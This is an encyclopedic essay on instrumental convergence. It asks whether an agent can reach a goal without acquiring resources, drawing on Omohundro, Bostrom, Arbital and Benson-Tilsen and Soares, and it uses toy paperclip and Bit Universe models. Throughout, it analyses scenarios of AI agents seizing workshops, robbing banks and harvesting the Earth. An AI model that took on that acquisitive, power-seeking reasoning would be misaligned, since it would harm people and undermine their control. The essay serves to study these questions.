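# Whether an agent can satisfy its terminal goal without acquiring resources

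## What the question asks

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by the outcomes it expects from them. A person is an agent, and so, loosely, are a company and a chess program. Since 2008, several writers on AI have argued that capable agents would tend to acquire money, energy, matter and computing power almost regardless of their ultimate goals, because these resources help with nearly any goal. Yet many goals seem to require no new resources. Someone who wants a cup of tea and has water, a kettle and a teabag can simply make it. The question is whether an artificial agent could likewise reach its goal with only what it already has, and whether it would do so, which is considerably harder to show.

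The argument about acquiring resources goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that one of these was to acquire resources. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example of a harmless-looking system that would have such drives was a chess-playing robot.

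Four years after Omohundro's paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the version of the idea that later authors still quote, which he called "instrumental convergence". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) claimed that several instrumental values, things worth having as means, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue these values. Resource acquisition is the last of the five he discusses. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom's claim allows exceptions, since a "wide range" of goals is not all goals.

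### Goals, policies and resources

A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a final goal, is what an agent values for its own sake. A woman who flies to Lisbon to see her brother values the visit in this way, and the plane ticket only as a means to it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that everyone on a plane may have bought a ticket without having a special motive to buy tickets. Similarly, an agent could collect resources all day without valuing them for their own sake. If the terminal goal is itself to have more money, as it is for a miser, no policy can satisfy it without acquisition, so the question is interesting only for goals that are not themselves about resources.

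A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. A commuter's policy might be to cycle on dry days, take the bus in the rain and work from home when the buses are on strike. A policy includes contingencies as well as the main plan, so "use the wire in the drawer, and go out for more if it snaps" counts as a policy of sometimes acquiring resources, even if the wire usually holds.

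Resource acquisition means gaining control of matter, energy, computing power, money or access that the agent did not have at the start. A cook who makes soup from what is in her kitchen uses gas and onions but acquires nothing. If she buys more onions or borrows a neighbour's pan, she does acquire something, even though she has stolen nothing. Using resources has to be distinguished from acquiring them because every action uses some. Omohundro, in a passage that Arbital quotes, points out that all computation and physical action take space, time, matter and free energy. A frugal policy therefore still uses resources, but it pursues the goal with only those the agent already has or was given.

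Some goals, such as posting a letter, are limited, meaning that a finite result achieves them completely. Others, such as becoming as rich as possible, can always be pursued further. A limited goal does not necessarily limit the effort an agent would put into reaching it. Bostrom describes the goal of making 32 paperclips as only "apparently" very limited, since an agent may never be wholly certain that it has succeeded.

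### Maximisers and satisficers

To get from goals to choices, one needs some way of comparing policies whose results are uncertain. The standard tool is expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more, and the expected utility of a policy is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome under that policy:

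E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Suppose a traveller trying to catch a train would get to the station in time on 90 days out of 100 by bus and on 97 by taxi. If catching the train is worth 1 to her, missing it is worth 0, and she cares about nothing else, the bus has an expected utility of 0.90 and the taxi 0.97. When an agent cares only about whether it meets a goal, scored 1 or 0, its expected utility equals its probability of success. But if the taxi fare bothers her as much as a loss of 0.1 would, the taxi's expected utility drops to 0.87 and the bus is the better choice. The best policy therefore depends on everything in her utility function, including how much she minds the fare.

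A maximiser chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which Arbital writes as π* = argmax E[U | π]. It does so even if that policy is only slightly better than the alternatives. For example, a maximiser who cared only about catching her train would take a taxi that raised her chance of catching it from 0.900 to 0.901.

Few people live like that, and the economist Herbert Simon built a theory on that fact. He started from a field study of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about what the playgrounds were for, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. Economics textbooks advised them to balance the marginal returns on the two. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture that they couldn't, because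 nobody had a measure of either return. People in such a position may look for a satisfactory choice instead of the best one, which Simon called satisficing.

Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, finds the idea of satisficing already in Simon's 1947 book, *Administrative Behavior*, whereas Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, credit his 1955 article, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The dates are compatible, since Simon regarded his 1955 and 1956 papers as first steps towards formalizing what the book had left vague.

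In that account the decision maker has an aspiration level, the least that she will accept, and searches through the alternatives until she finds one that meets it. In Artinger and colleagues' example of choosing a house, the buyer may have one aspiration level for the price, another for the floor space and another for the location, and she never has to combine them into a single score. If several houses fail, she may lower one of the levels and keep looking.

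Discussions of AI usually use a simplified version of satisficing, in which a satisficer is an agent that accepts any policy whose expected result reaches a set threshold. This version keeps Simon's rule but mostly drops his reason for it. His satisficer accepts a good enough option because finding the best one is too difficult or impossible. An AI designer may want the same behaviour from a system that could easily find the optimum, and whether such a system would keep satisficing is a separate problem. Artinger and colleagues also report that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do very well when it doesn't. In a toy example with known probabilities, then, a satisficer will accept less than it could get, as measured by its own utility function.

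Satisficing is easily confused with having a limited goal, partly because of how Simon set up his model. He suggested valuing an outcome at 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, which looks very much like a limited goal. With no uncertainty the difference hardly matters, because any policy that reaches a satisfactory outcome scores 1 and none can score more. Under uncertainty it matters a great deal, because an agent that values outcomes this way can still be a maximiser, and it will then prefer a 0.98 chance of a satisfactory outcome to a 0.97 chance.

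### Ten paperclips

Suppose an agent has to make ten paperclips. Success is worth 1 to it, failure is worth 0, and it values nothing else. It has three policies available. Policy A uses the wire already on the desk. Policy B buys spare wire, in case some breaks, and a camera for checking the finished clips. Policy C takes over the workshop and its power supply. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

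| Policy | What the agent acquires | Probability of ten clips | Failures in 10,000 attempts | Maximiser | Satisficer, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0.98 | 200 | Rejects | Accepts |
| B | Spare wire, a camera | 0.995 | 50 | Rejects | Accepts |
| C | The workshop and its power supply | 0.9999, if the takeover succeeds | 1 | Chooses | Accepts |

The last two columns assume that the takeover is certain to succeed. On that assumption the maximiser chooses C, for a gain of 0.0049 over B, and the satisficer accepts all three.

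The 0.9999 figure assumes that the takeover works. Let s be the probability that it does, and suppose that if it fails, somebody switches the agent off and no paperclips get made. The overall chance of success under C is then 0.9999 × s, which beats B only if s is above roughly 0.995. Even if s is 0.99, C comes to a little under 0.99, so the maximiser buys the wire and the camera. If a failed takeover did no harm and the agent could carry on with A, C would beat B once s passed about 0.75. So even for a maximiser with a very simple goal, the choice between buying equipment and seizing the building depends on facts about the workshop that the goal doesn't mention.

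A maximiser that values only clips will never choose the frugal policy, A, while B is available. That could change if buying things lowered the agent's utility, as the taxi fare did for the traveller. With a reduction of 0.02, B would be worth 0.975, which is less than A.

The table shows which policies the satisficer accepts, but not which one it chooses. When s is above about 0.95, all three policies meet the threshold, so the choice depends on how the agent selects among them. If it searches in Simon's manner, starting with what is within reach, it finds A first and stops there. If some other process presents C first, it takes C. If it picks at random among the three, it acquires something two times out of three. The level of the threshold also matters. An engineer who raised it to 0.99 to make paperclip production more dependable would rule out A, the only policy that acquires nothing,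 perhaps without noticing.

### Existence, choice and amount

The question of whether an agent can satisfy its terminal goal without acquiring resources has three parts. Is there a policy that achieves the goal without acquiring any? Would the agent choose such a policy? If the agent does acquire resources, how much would it acquire?

Whether a policy exists that achieves the goal without acquiring resources depends on the goal, the starting resources and the standard of success, not on how the agent makes decisions. In the paperclip example, policy A qualifies if a 98 per cent chance of success is enough, but not if success must be certain, a standard that policy C also fails. Whether the agent chooses such a policy also depends on its decision rule and the other policies available. A maximiser may reject policy A while a satisficer accepts it, although its chance of success is the same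 in both cases.

In another plane-ticket example from Arbital, a $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but that is a poor reason to expect her to buy it when someone else sells one for $400. Arbital uses the example against careless arguments for convergence, which show that some strategy beats doing nothing and conclude that agents would adopt it, without comparing it with the alternatives. The example works equally well against the careless argument that an agent would leave the world alone because it can reach its goal that way, which also omits this comparison.

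We can infer even less from the existence of A about how much the agent will acquire. If C is not on the list, the maximiser acquires a roll of wire and a camera. If C is on the list and the takeover is certain to succeed, the same maximiser acquires the building and its electricity. The agent passes over a frugal policy in both cases, yet hardly anyone would be equally worried by the two results. An agent may also acquire very little when no frugal policy exists. If the desk were bare, any agent that succeeded would have to acquire something, but for a satisficer that might be a metre of wire.

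The philosopher David Thorstad similarly divides Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates the claim that certain things would make many goals more likely to be achieved from the claim that many agents would pursue those things. He distinguishes both from a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue those things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it.

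The paperclip agent already fits the weakest of these claims. More wire and a camera raise its chances even though the frugal policy A exists, so it may be true both that resources help with almost any goal and that a frugal policy is usually available. Thorstad's bank example is less useful for predicting what this agent would do. He leaves the money where it is because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, while the agent cares only about ten paperclips. Only its decision rule, or the disadvantages and risks of leaving, could keep it at the desk.

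## The case that almost any goal calls for more resources

The paperclip agent rejected its frugal policy because spare wire and a camera made it slightly more likely to produce ten clips. Omohundro and Bostrom think that nearly every capable agent would have a similar reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, agree. They can all accept that frugal policies exist, but they claim that such a policy is hardly ever the best one available and that a sufficiently capable agent picks the best one.

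### Why more might always help

The argument starts from the fact that every action takes some space, time, matter and energy. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) added the premise that an agent with more of these resources can do better at almost any goal.

The second premise is much easier to doubt. A gardener needs water, but she wouldn't necessarily be better off with a lake. Omohundro himself qualified the premise in the same talk, saying he expected an agent to look for more resources if having more would help with its goals.

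He thought this would usually be true. Adapting a joke that programmers turn pizza into code, he described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". One system might turn matter and energy into money and another into world peace, but both would seek the same inputs.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this to his chess robot, whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would want computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, and it would have a motive to get them by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would also want them early, so that it could use them for longer and stop others from taking them first. The argument depends a good deal on the goal being to win as many games as possible, because a robot that only had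 to win one game against a weak club player would have little use for a tutor.

An agent can also get more out of what it has. Omohundro lists efficiency as a separate drive, since a better algorithm takes resources to develop only once but helps for the rest of the system's life. This is the closest his account comes to a reason for frugality, but whether it leads an agent to use less depends on its goal. A robot that learns to win twice as many chess games per joule needs half the energy for a fixed number of wins. If it wants as many wins as possible, each additional joule now brings it twice as many, which gives it more reason to acquire energy.

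Omohundro's argument that an agent would acquire more resources, and not merely benefit from them, depends on the agent being a maximiser. He argued that any other agent wastes resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere she likes better. Evolution removes such flaws only where animals encounter them. Omohundro remembered a bird that spent hours every day for a month attacking its reflection in the bumper of his family's car. A system able to redesign itself would look for its flaws in advance and remove them.

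That is a reason to expect an agent to have consistent preferences, but not necessarily to want many resources. An agent that consistently prefers to use as little energy as possible also avoids driving in circles. Omohundro accepted that an explicit goal can override the drive to acquire, but added that this has an economic cost, which falls on the agent's other goals. If the agent values avoiding acquisition, it may still be getting exactly what it wants.

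### Acquiring against never acquiring

Arbital begins with the example of an explorer who finds giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables, on a distant planet. The explorer would conclude that somebody had built them, without knowing what for. Arbital starts here because the inference covers many possible purposes. Anyone who wants to make cars or computers has to move energy, and the best way to do it probably doesn't vary much with the product.

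Some of the policies open to an agent involve acquiring resources at some point, and the rest never do. For any goal, we can ask which group contains the best policy. Arbital considers four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and filling galaxies with happy civilisations. The results would be very different, but the best policy for each goal seems to involve acquiring resources. If the same is true of most goals, acquiring resources is a convergent strategy.

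It isn't enough that something in X beats doing nothing. The $20,000 plane ticket beats staying at home, and loses to the $400 one. One has to compare the best policy in each class:

max E[U | π] over π in X  >  max E[U | π] over π in not-X.

In the paperclip example, with the takeover off the list, this means comparing policy B at 0.995 with policy A at 0.98.

Arbital also suggests a definition of "most goals". It covers every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple programming language, that works as a utility function an agent could realistically compute and plan with. Acquisition is convergent if the best policy for at least 90 per cent of these goals is in X. Arbital does not carry out this count. It relies on an intuitive judgement of whether the goals would pass, so it does not prove the claim, whereas later theorems do prove results about most reward functions.

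The judgement that almost any goal calls for more resources is more plausible for a broad class of policies than for a narrow one. Mining resources with pickaxes would lose to almost any modern method, but the class "acquire resources" includes pickaxes, modern methods, honest trade, theft and whatever a cleverer agent might invent. The class loses only if a single policy that acquires nothing beats all of them. The alternative, never acquiring resources, is narrow because it excludes even a policy of fetching more wire only if the first piece snaps. Arbital compares the choice to a very complicated game in which a strong player must declare at the start whether it will gather more resources later or never gather any. A player who chooses "never" gives up an option in every situation that might come up.

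But X is so broad that belonging to it reveals very little about how an agent will behave. It includes both policy B, which acquires a roll of wire, and policy C, which steals a workshop. We can't always solve this by ranking policies by how much they acquire, because some exchange one resource for another, as when someone sells a factory for cash. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thought the claim might not predict much, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

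Arbital makes the argument more definite by using a crude plan to set a lower bound on what an agent would achieve. If spreading as far as possible and turning all the matter within reach into paperclips would yield 10^55 paperclips, then an unopposed superintelligent paperclip maximiser should end up with at least 10^55, whatever it actually does. Anyone who expects it to leave the matter alone must describe a plan that does so and still makes more. Arbital thinks a plan without acquisition is unlikely to make 10^60. The same comparison counts against the hope that such an agent would trade with people and respect their property, if that yields fewer paperclips than taking everything.

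This argument is persuasive for a goal that keeps rewarding further results. When the goal is ten paperclips, the bar is much lower. A modest plan only has to beat the crude plan's probability of success, which is slightly below 1, and it might do so or come so close that small risks determine which plan is better.

### One more joule

When would an agent use everything it could reach? Arbital gives a sufficient condition. For every plan π₁ there is another plan π₂ such that

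E[U | π₂] > E[U | π₁], and π₂ uses one more joule of energy.

If the supply of energy is finite, this condition applies to every plan that leaves at least one joule unused. If the agent's best plan left a joule unused, some other plan would use that joule and have a higher expected utility, so the first plan would not be the best. The best plan therefore uses all the energy there is. With an infinite supply there would be no best plan, because there would always be a better one.

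Both plans are complete, so π₂ must include everything needed to get the extra joule. The condition therefore accounts for what the agent gives up to get more resources, while Omohundro's premise is only about having them, which is nearly always useful.

The condition that more resources always serve the goal more or less holds for an agent that maximises paperclips, because more energy makes more clips. Taken literally, the condition can fail for small amounts. If a clip takes 100 joules, a single extra joule may make no difference, so the agent might leave 99 joules unused.

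Keeping a button pressed for as long as possible is a better test, since a pressed button doesn't seem to come in larger and smaller amounts. The goal looks tiny, but it is endless because the button can stay pressed for longer and the agent can become surer that it will. Arbital describes an agent building fortresses around the button and storing energy to keep it in repair. If one plan keeps the button down with probability 0.999..., the agent will prefer a plan with slightly more nines, even if that plan uses up another star.

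An agent can complete the goal of making ten paperclips by Friday, and its utility can't rise above 1. But more resources may still raise its expected utility by making success more likely. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.98 chance of success, and each joule it spends on checking halves the remaining chance of failure. Its chance of success rises to 0.99, then 0.995, then 0.9975. After 20 joules, the chance of failure is about one in 52 million, and the next joule would reduce it by about one in 105 million. A maximiser with no other concerns would still want that joule. Bostrom's later example of an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips relies on small gains of this kind.

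The condition fails if there is a plan that another joule of energy can't improve. This happens if the agent can become completely certain of success, or if it rounds a chance of one in a billion down to zero. It also happens if energy can't reduce the remaining risk, for example when the only thing that could still go wrong is that the customer cancelled the order yesterday. It happens too if getting the joule would lower the chance of success more than using it would raise it. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of being switched off each time it leaves the desk should not leave it to raise its chance of success by one in 105 million. The utility function may also penalize using more resources, as in Arbital's exception for low-impact agents whose goals need only a bounded effort.

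None of this makes the frugal policy best. The condition is sufficient for an agent to use every joule, but it isn't necessary for the agent to acquire something. In the workshop, the agent stops at wire and a camera because a takeover is risky, so the condition fails, yet policy B still belongs to X. A maximiser would stay frugal only if even the easiest, most useful acquisition weren't worth making, and it would take everything only if the last unit were worth taking as well as the first. Many cases fall between these, where it would acquire some resources and then stop.

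Some goals are finite but hard to achieve, which makes them more like open-ended goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof. A single proof would complete the goal, but until the machine finds one, more computers may well improve its chances by far more than one in 105 million.

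### When the next unit costs almost nothing

If gains shrink as an agent acquires more, its behaviour depends on whether costs shrink too. Bostrom argues that they do.

Bostrom notes that people want much more than they need partly for comfort, and to a great extent for status, friends and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a superintelligence without social rivals would settle for enough computing power to run its own mind. The value of resources depends on what an agent can make with them, and with mature technology it could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backup copies or defences. These projects could easily use up more than one planet.

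Acquiring resources would meanwhile become easier. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent able to make one could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lived there, by building and launching only the first. Even small gains would then justify the effort. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, would have a reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the surplus to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

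Bostrom argues that an impatient agent might regard probes launched in the distant future as almost worthless and still never reach a date at which it would prefer to stop launching them. Suppose the agent values an outcome half as much for each century it is delayed, and each probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units a century after launch. At launch, the return is worth 1.5 units, so the probe is worth sending. For a launch a million years from now, the agent discounts the resources used and the return by the same factor, so the return is still worth 1.5 times the resources used.

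Bostrom acknowledges that the argument is strongest for a single superintelligence without serious rivals. Acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily get them or turn them into something useful. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody fully understands.

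An agent would also have to want something that more resources could still improve. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI probably would. People can get enough oxygen, but someone who enjoys improving the world and keeps finding cheap and easy ways to do it never has enough. That one insatiable preference makes her preferences as a whole insatiable. An AI might likewise have hundreds of preferences, satisfy nearly all of them with the output of a single nuclear power plant, and want the rest of the universe for the one that remained.

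If an agent's utility is the sum of its preferences, a single preference that can never be fully satisfied gives it a reason to acquire more resources. Once the other preferences are satisfied, spending more on that one takes nothing away from them, however little weight it has. The likelihood of having such a preference depends on how the agent got its preferences. To use invented figures, if an agent has 20 preferences and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being satiable, the chance that all 20 are satiable is only about 12 per cent. This calculation no longer applies if a designer caps the agent's total utility, or if whatever makes one preference satiable tends to make the others satiable too. The sum may also include a preference against taking things.

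### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned these arguments into a mathematical model to find out whether an agent would leave a part of the world alone if it didn't care what happened there.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent assigns its resources to the regions and takes an action in each. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action may change the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources. Its utility is a sum of one term per region, calculated from that region's final state, and it picks the strategy with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends in.

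A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and, at least once, produces new ones. If it borrows nothing, it is a free lunch. The term is meant to cover things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back. The formal definition is stricter, since every step has to return what it used.

The main theorem concerns a region i to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from i. Suppose that some strategy for those regions would yield more than u if the agent had extra resources, and that a cheap lunch in i can supply them without using any resources the strategy already uses. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from i.

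A strategy that takes nothing from region i gets at most u utility from the other regions, plus a constant for region i. Combining the cheap lunch with the better strategy gets more than u from the other regions, plus the same constant, which proves that no strategy that leaves i unexploited can be optimal. The result extends to agents that do care about region i. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent will still exploit it whenever the better strategy yields more than u + Δ from the other regions.

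They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but weights some regions more than others.

In a simple example, an agent can act on two regions of four cells each. The home region starts as four 0s, and every 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. People live in the other region, h, where every 1 is worth w to the agent. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of its home cells to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s at home. If it burns all of h, it can change all four home cells to 1s.

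| Region h at the start | Weight w | Utility if the agent leaves h alone | Utility if it burns all of h | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 1s | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Burn h |
| Four 1s | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Burn h |
| Four 1s | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Leave h alone |
| Four 0s | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Burn h |

The extended theorem gives the threshold for the rows that start with four 1s. In these rows u is 2, the better strategy yields 4, and Δ is 4w, so the agent is bound to exploit h if w is below 0.5. The agent cares about h equally in the last two rows, but it leaves h alone only when it likes what is already there, and otherwise uses it for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the Bit Universe agent never leaves region h alone, whatever its values. The third row shows that this claim is slightly too strong. The exception offers little comfort, because h has to start in the state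 that the agent values most, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider it unlikely that an agent's values would coincide with complicated human ones.

An agent may leave a region's resources alone because extracting them would use more resources than it would yield, because it has no use for them, or because it cares enough about the region and prefers it more or less as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that an agent will trade with the inhabitants as long as it gains more from trade than it could by force.

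Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent could still gain by taking the Earth's resources, even though space contains far more energy. They are responding to a popular reason for optimism, which is that with so much energy in space, nobody would bother with the Earth. By their figures, a square metre of land receives roughly 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10^8 joules more. An agent could take both the asteroids and the Earth, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded.

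The abundance of space does matter if the agent cares about people even slightly. In the table, h is half the universe, so saving it takes a fairly strong preference. If the Earth offered only a trillionth of what the agent could get elsewhere, a preference of about that strength might be enough. A reply to the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes this argument, saying that a moderately advanced civilisation could spare humanity by giving up very little. The preference would have to be for people roughly as they are, or the agent would be in the fourth row of the table. An agent with no preference for people would take the Earth's resources too, however small their share of the total.

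In the model, an agent with a limited goal may or may not acquire more resources. If it can make ten paperclips with complete certainty from what is on the desk, extra resources cannot raise its utility, and the main theorem no longer applies. A weaker theorem in the same paper shows that if the agent is indifferent to a region and a compatible "cheap lunch" exists there, at least one optimal strategy exploits the region. Staying at the desk is also optimal, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares deliberately don't specify how their agent breaks ties.

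The theorems depend on the generous assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each action will do and can search through every strategy. They also assume that resources never harm the agent, since having more can only add to its available actions, whereas in the workshop somebody might notice the missing wire. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, and the authors admit that they can represent its destruction, or an increase in its intelligence, only crudely. They caution that the results may have little bearing on what a real, limited algorithm would find.

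The model shows that an agent's indifference to a region doesn't protect that region, but not that most goals benefit from more resources. The main theorem assumes that the resources make a better result possible, which is Omohundro's second premise. The authors expect anyone who already agrees with Omohundro to find the mathematics trivial. For anyone who doesn't, it is mainly useful for showing which assumption to dispute. Thorstad has examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity.

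### What the view leaves open

Even defenders of convergence present it as a claim about defaults. In Arbital's example, someone who treasures a particular oak won't fell it for timber, however many other possible people would. Similarly, once we know an agent's goal and situation, we learn nothing more about that agent from the proportion of conceivable goals that favour acquisition. That proportion is useful mainly when we don't know the goal, or when we suspect that the designers failed to give the agent the one they intended.

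The view also doesn't require an agent to want resources for their own sake. A strong chess program will usually protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't dismantle a working paperclip factory for its steel until the factory had made all the clips it was going to make. Arbital notes that adding a term for owning things to the utility function would get in the way, because the agent might then hoard steel it could have made into clips. So an agent giving up resources is evidence against the view only if keeping them would have served its goal better.

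To seek resources as a means to its goal, an agent has to see that they would help. Arbital's example is a program that understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. A system could also learn to seek resources with less insight. If programmers add computing power and the system then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led them to add it, and the system may repeat that behaviour.

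These arguments don't predict what developers will build, because engineers don't choose goals by drawing programs of up to 1,000 bits at random, even if most such programs describe acquisitive agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that developers could either avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or give such an agent a goal that makes it treat the regions where people live as people would want. According to Arbital, developers might aim for systems with bounded tasks and small effects, and might succeed, but the work is likely to be difficult because a designer who got the limits wrong could end up with an agent that acquires as much as any other.

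## The case that one goal can be reached in too many ways to predict acquisition

Omohundro and Bostrom ask how many goals resources would help with. One can also start with a single goal and ask how many ways there are to reach it. An agent whose goal is "ten paperclips exist" could bend ten clips from the wire on the desk, find nine in a drawer and bend one more, or seize the workshop and run every machine. The clips could be steel or brass, and could end up anywhere. The goal doesn't specify wire, cameras or buildings, so someone who knows only the goal seems to have no grounds for predicting that the agent will acquire any of them.

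The many-means argument is right that the goal alone does not predict acquisition. But an agent chooses between policies by some rule, and that rule may favour acquisition even when the goal does not require it. The maximiser in the workshop buys spare wire, which is not part of its goal, because doing so raises its probability of success from 0.98 to 0.995.

There are infinitely many frugal policies, since the agent can bend the clips in any order and start at any minute of the day, but there are also infinitely many acquisitive ones, since it can buy any length of wire from any shop. The length of the list therefore doesn't strengthen the argument, because adding policies of both kinds favours whichever kind can reach the higher probability of success. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the wire on the desk is too brittle to bend. Then no frugal policy succeeds more than 98 per cent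 of the time, and a single trip to the shop that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time beats them all. If the wire is certainly sound and the only danger is an accident on the way to the shop, staying at the desk beats every shopping trip.

The online post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the space of plans does not by itself produce instrumental convergence. It uses "AI psychology" broadly, for anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals and rules of thumb. Under this definition, a list of plans alone is not enough to predict which one an agent will choose.

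### One hundred outcomes

How much does the sheer number of ways prove? Here is an illustration with invented numbers. There are 100 possible outcomes. The agent can bring about 5 of them with what it already has, and the other 95 only by acquiring something. Its goal counts k of the 100 outcomes as success, and we draw those k at random. The chance that a frugal policy is enough is the chance that at least one of the k is among the 5:

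P = 1 − C(95, k) / C(100, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that every successful outcome falls among the 95 that need acquisition. If only 1 outcome counts as success, a frugal policy suffices 5 per cent of the time. If 20 do, the figure is about 68 per cent, and if 50 do, about 97 per cent.

So some frugal policy will very probably satisfy an undemanding goal, even though the agent can reach only one outcome in twenty frugally. This is the strongest form of the many-means argument, and it is a good reason to reject the claim that agents must acquire resources to satisfy their goals.

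The variety of ways to reach a goal is a reason to doubt predictions that agents will acquire resources, but a much worse reason to expect that they won't. The next table gives the chance that an agent ends up with a frugal outcome, assuming it can bring about any of the 100 outcomes.

| Outcomes that count as success | Agent that prefers frugal outcomes | Agent that picks a successful outcome at random | Agent that prefers acquisitive outcomes |
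|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| 50 | 97% | 5% | 0% |

The agent that picks at random still has a 5 per cent chance of a frugal outcome however easy its goal becomes, because for every frugal outcome added to the successful ones, an average of 19 acquisitive outcomes are added too. A maximiser could behave like the agent in the second column or the one in the last. It acquires things whenever it can if that makes success slightly more likely, but if leaving the desk is risky, it stays there whenever it can.

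The random draw also assumes that an outcome is equally likely to count as success whether or not the agent can reach it with the resources it already has. This is rarely true of real goals. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be written in countless ways, in any notation and on any kind of paper, but all of them may need more computing power than the agent has. By contrast, someone standing in a kitchen who wants tea can already reach most of the successful outcomes.

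Another difficulty is that the estimate depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose we split each of the 100 into ten, according to the colour of a pen on the desk. There are now 1,000 outcomes, of which 50 are frugal, and ten outcomes satisfy a goal that only one satisfied before. If we draw those ten separately, the chance that a frugal policy suffices rises from 5 to about 40 per cent, although nothing about the agent or its wire has changed. Drawing them separately is a mistake, because an agent that doesn't care about pens will count either all ten versions of an outcome as success or none of them.

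### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether we can predict that a superintelligent agent will acquire resources if we know nothing about what it wants. He fixes the agent's options and draws its desires at random, rather than fixing its goal and counting outcomes. For the sake of argument, he accepts Bostrom's claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

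Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. Some people suggested to him that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology with far fewer drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there would be few is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

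Gallow's answer seems only half right. It works for an agent that cares about more than paperclips, such as how it spends its time or what happens to the asteroids. But if an agent values only paperclips, the only drawback of any action is the paperclips it uses up or forgoes, and better technology reduces that loss without any further assumption about the agent's desires. This is why Bostrom's argument about self-copying probes is a serious one.

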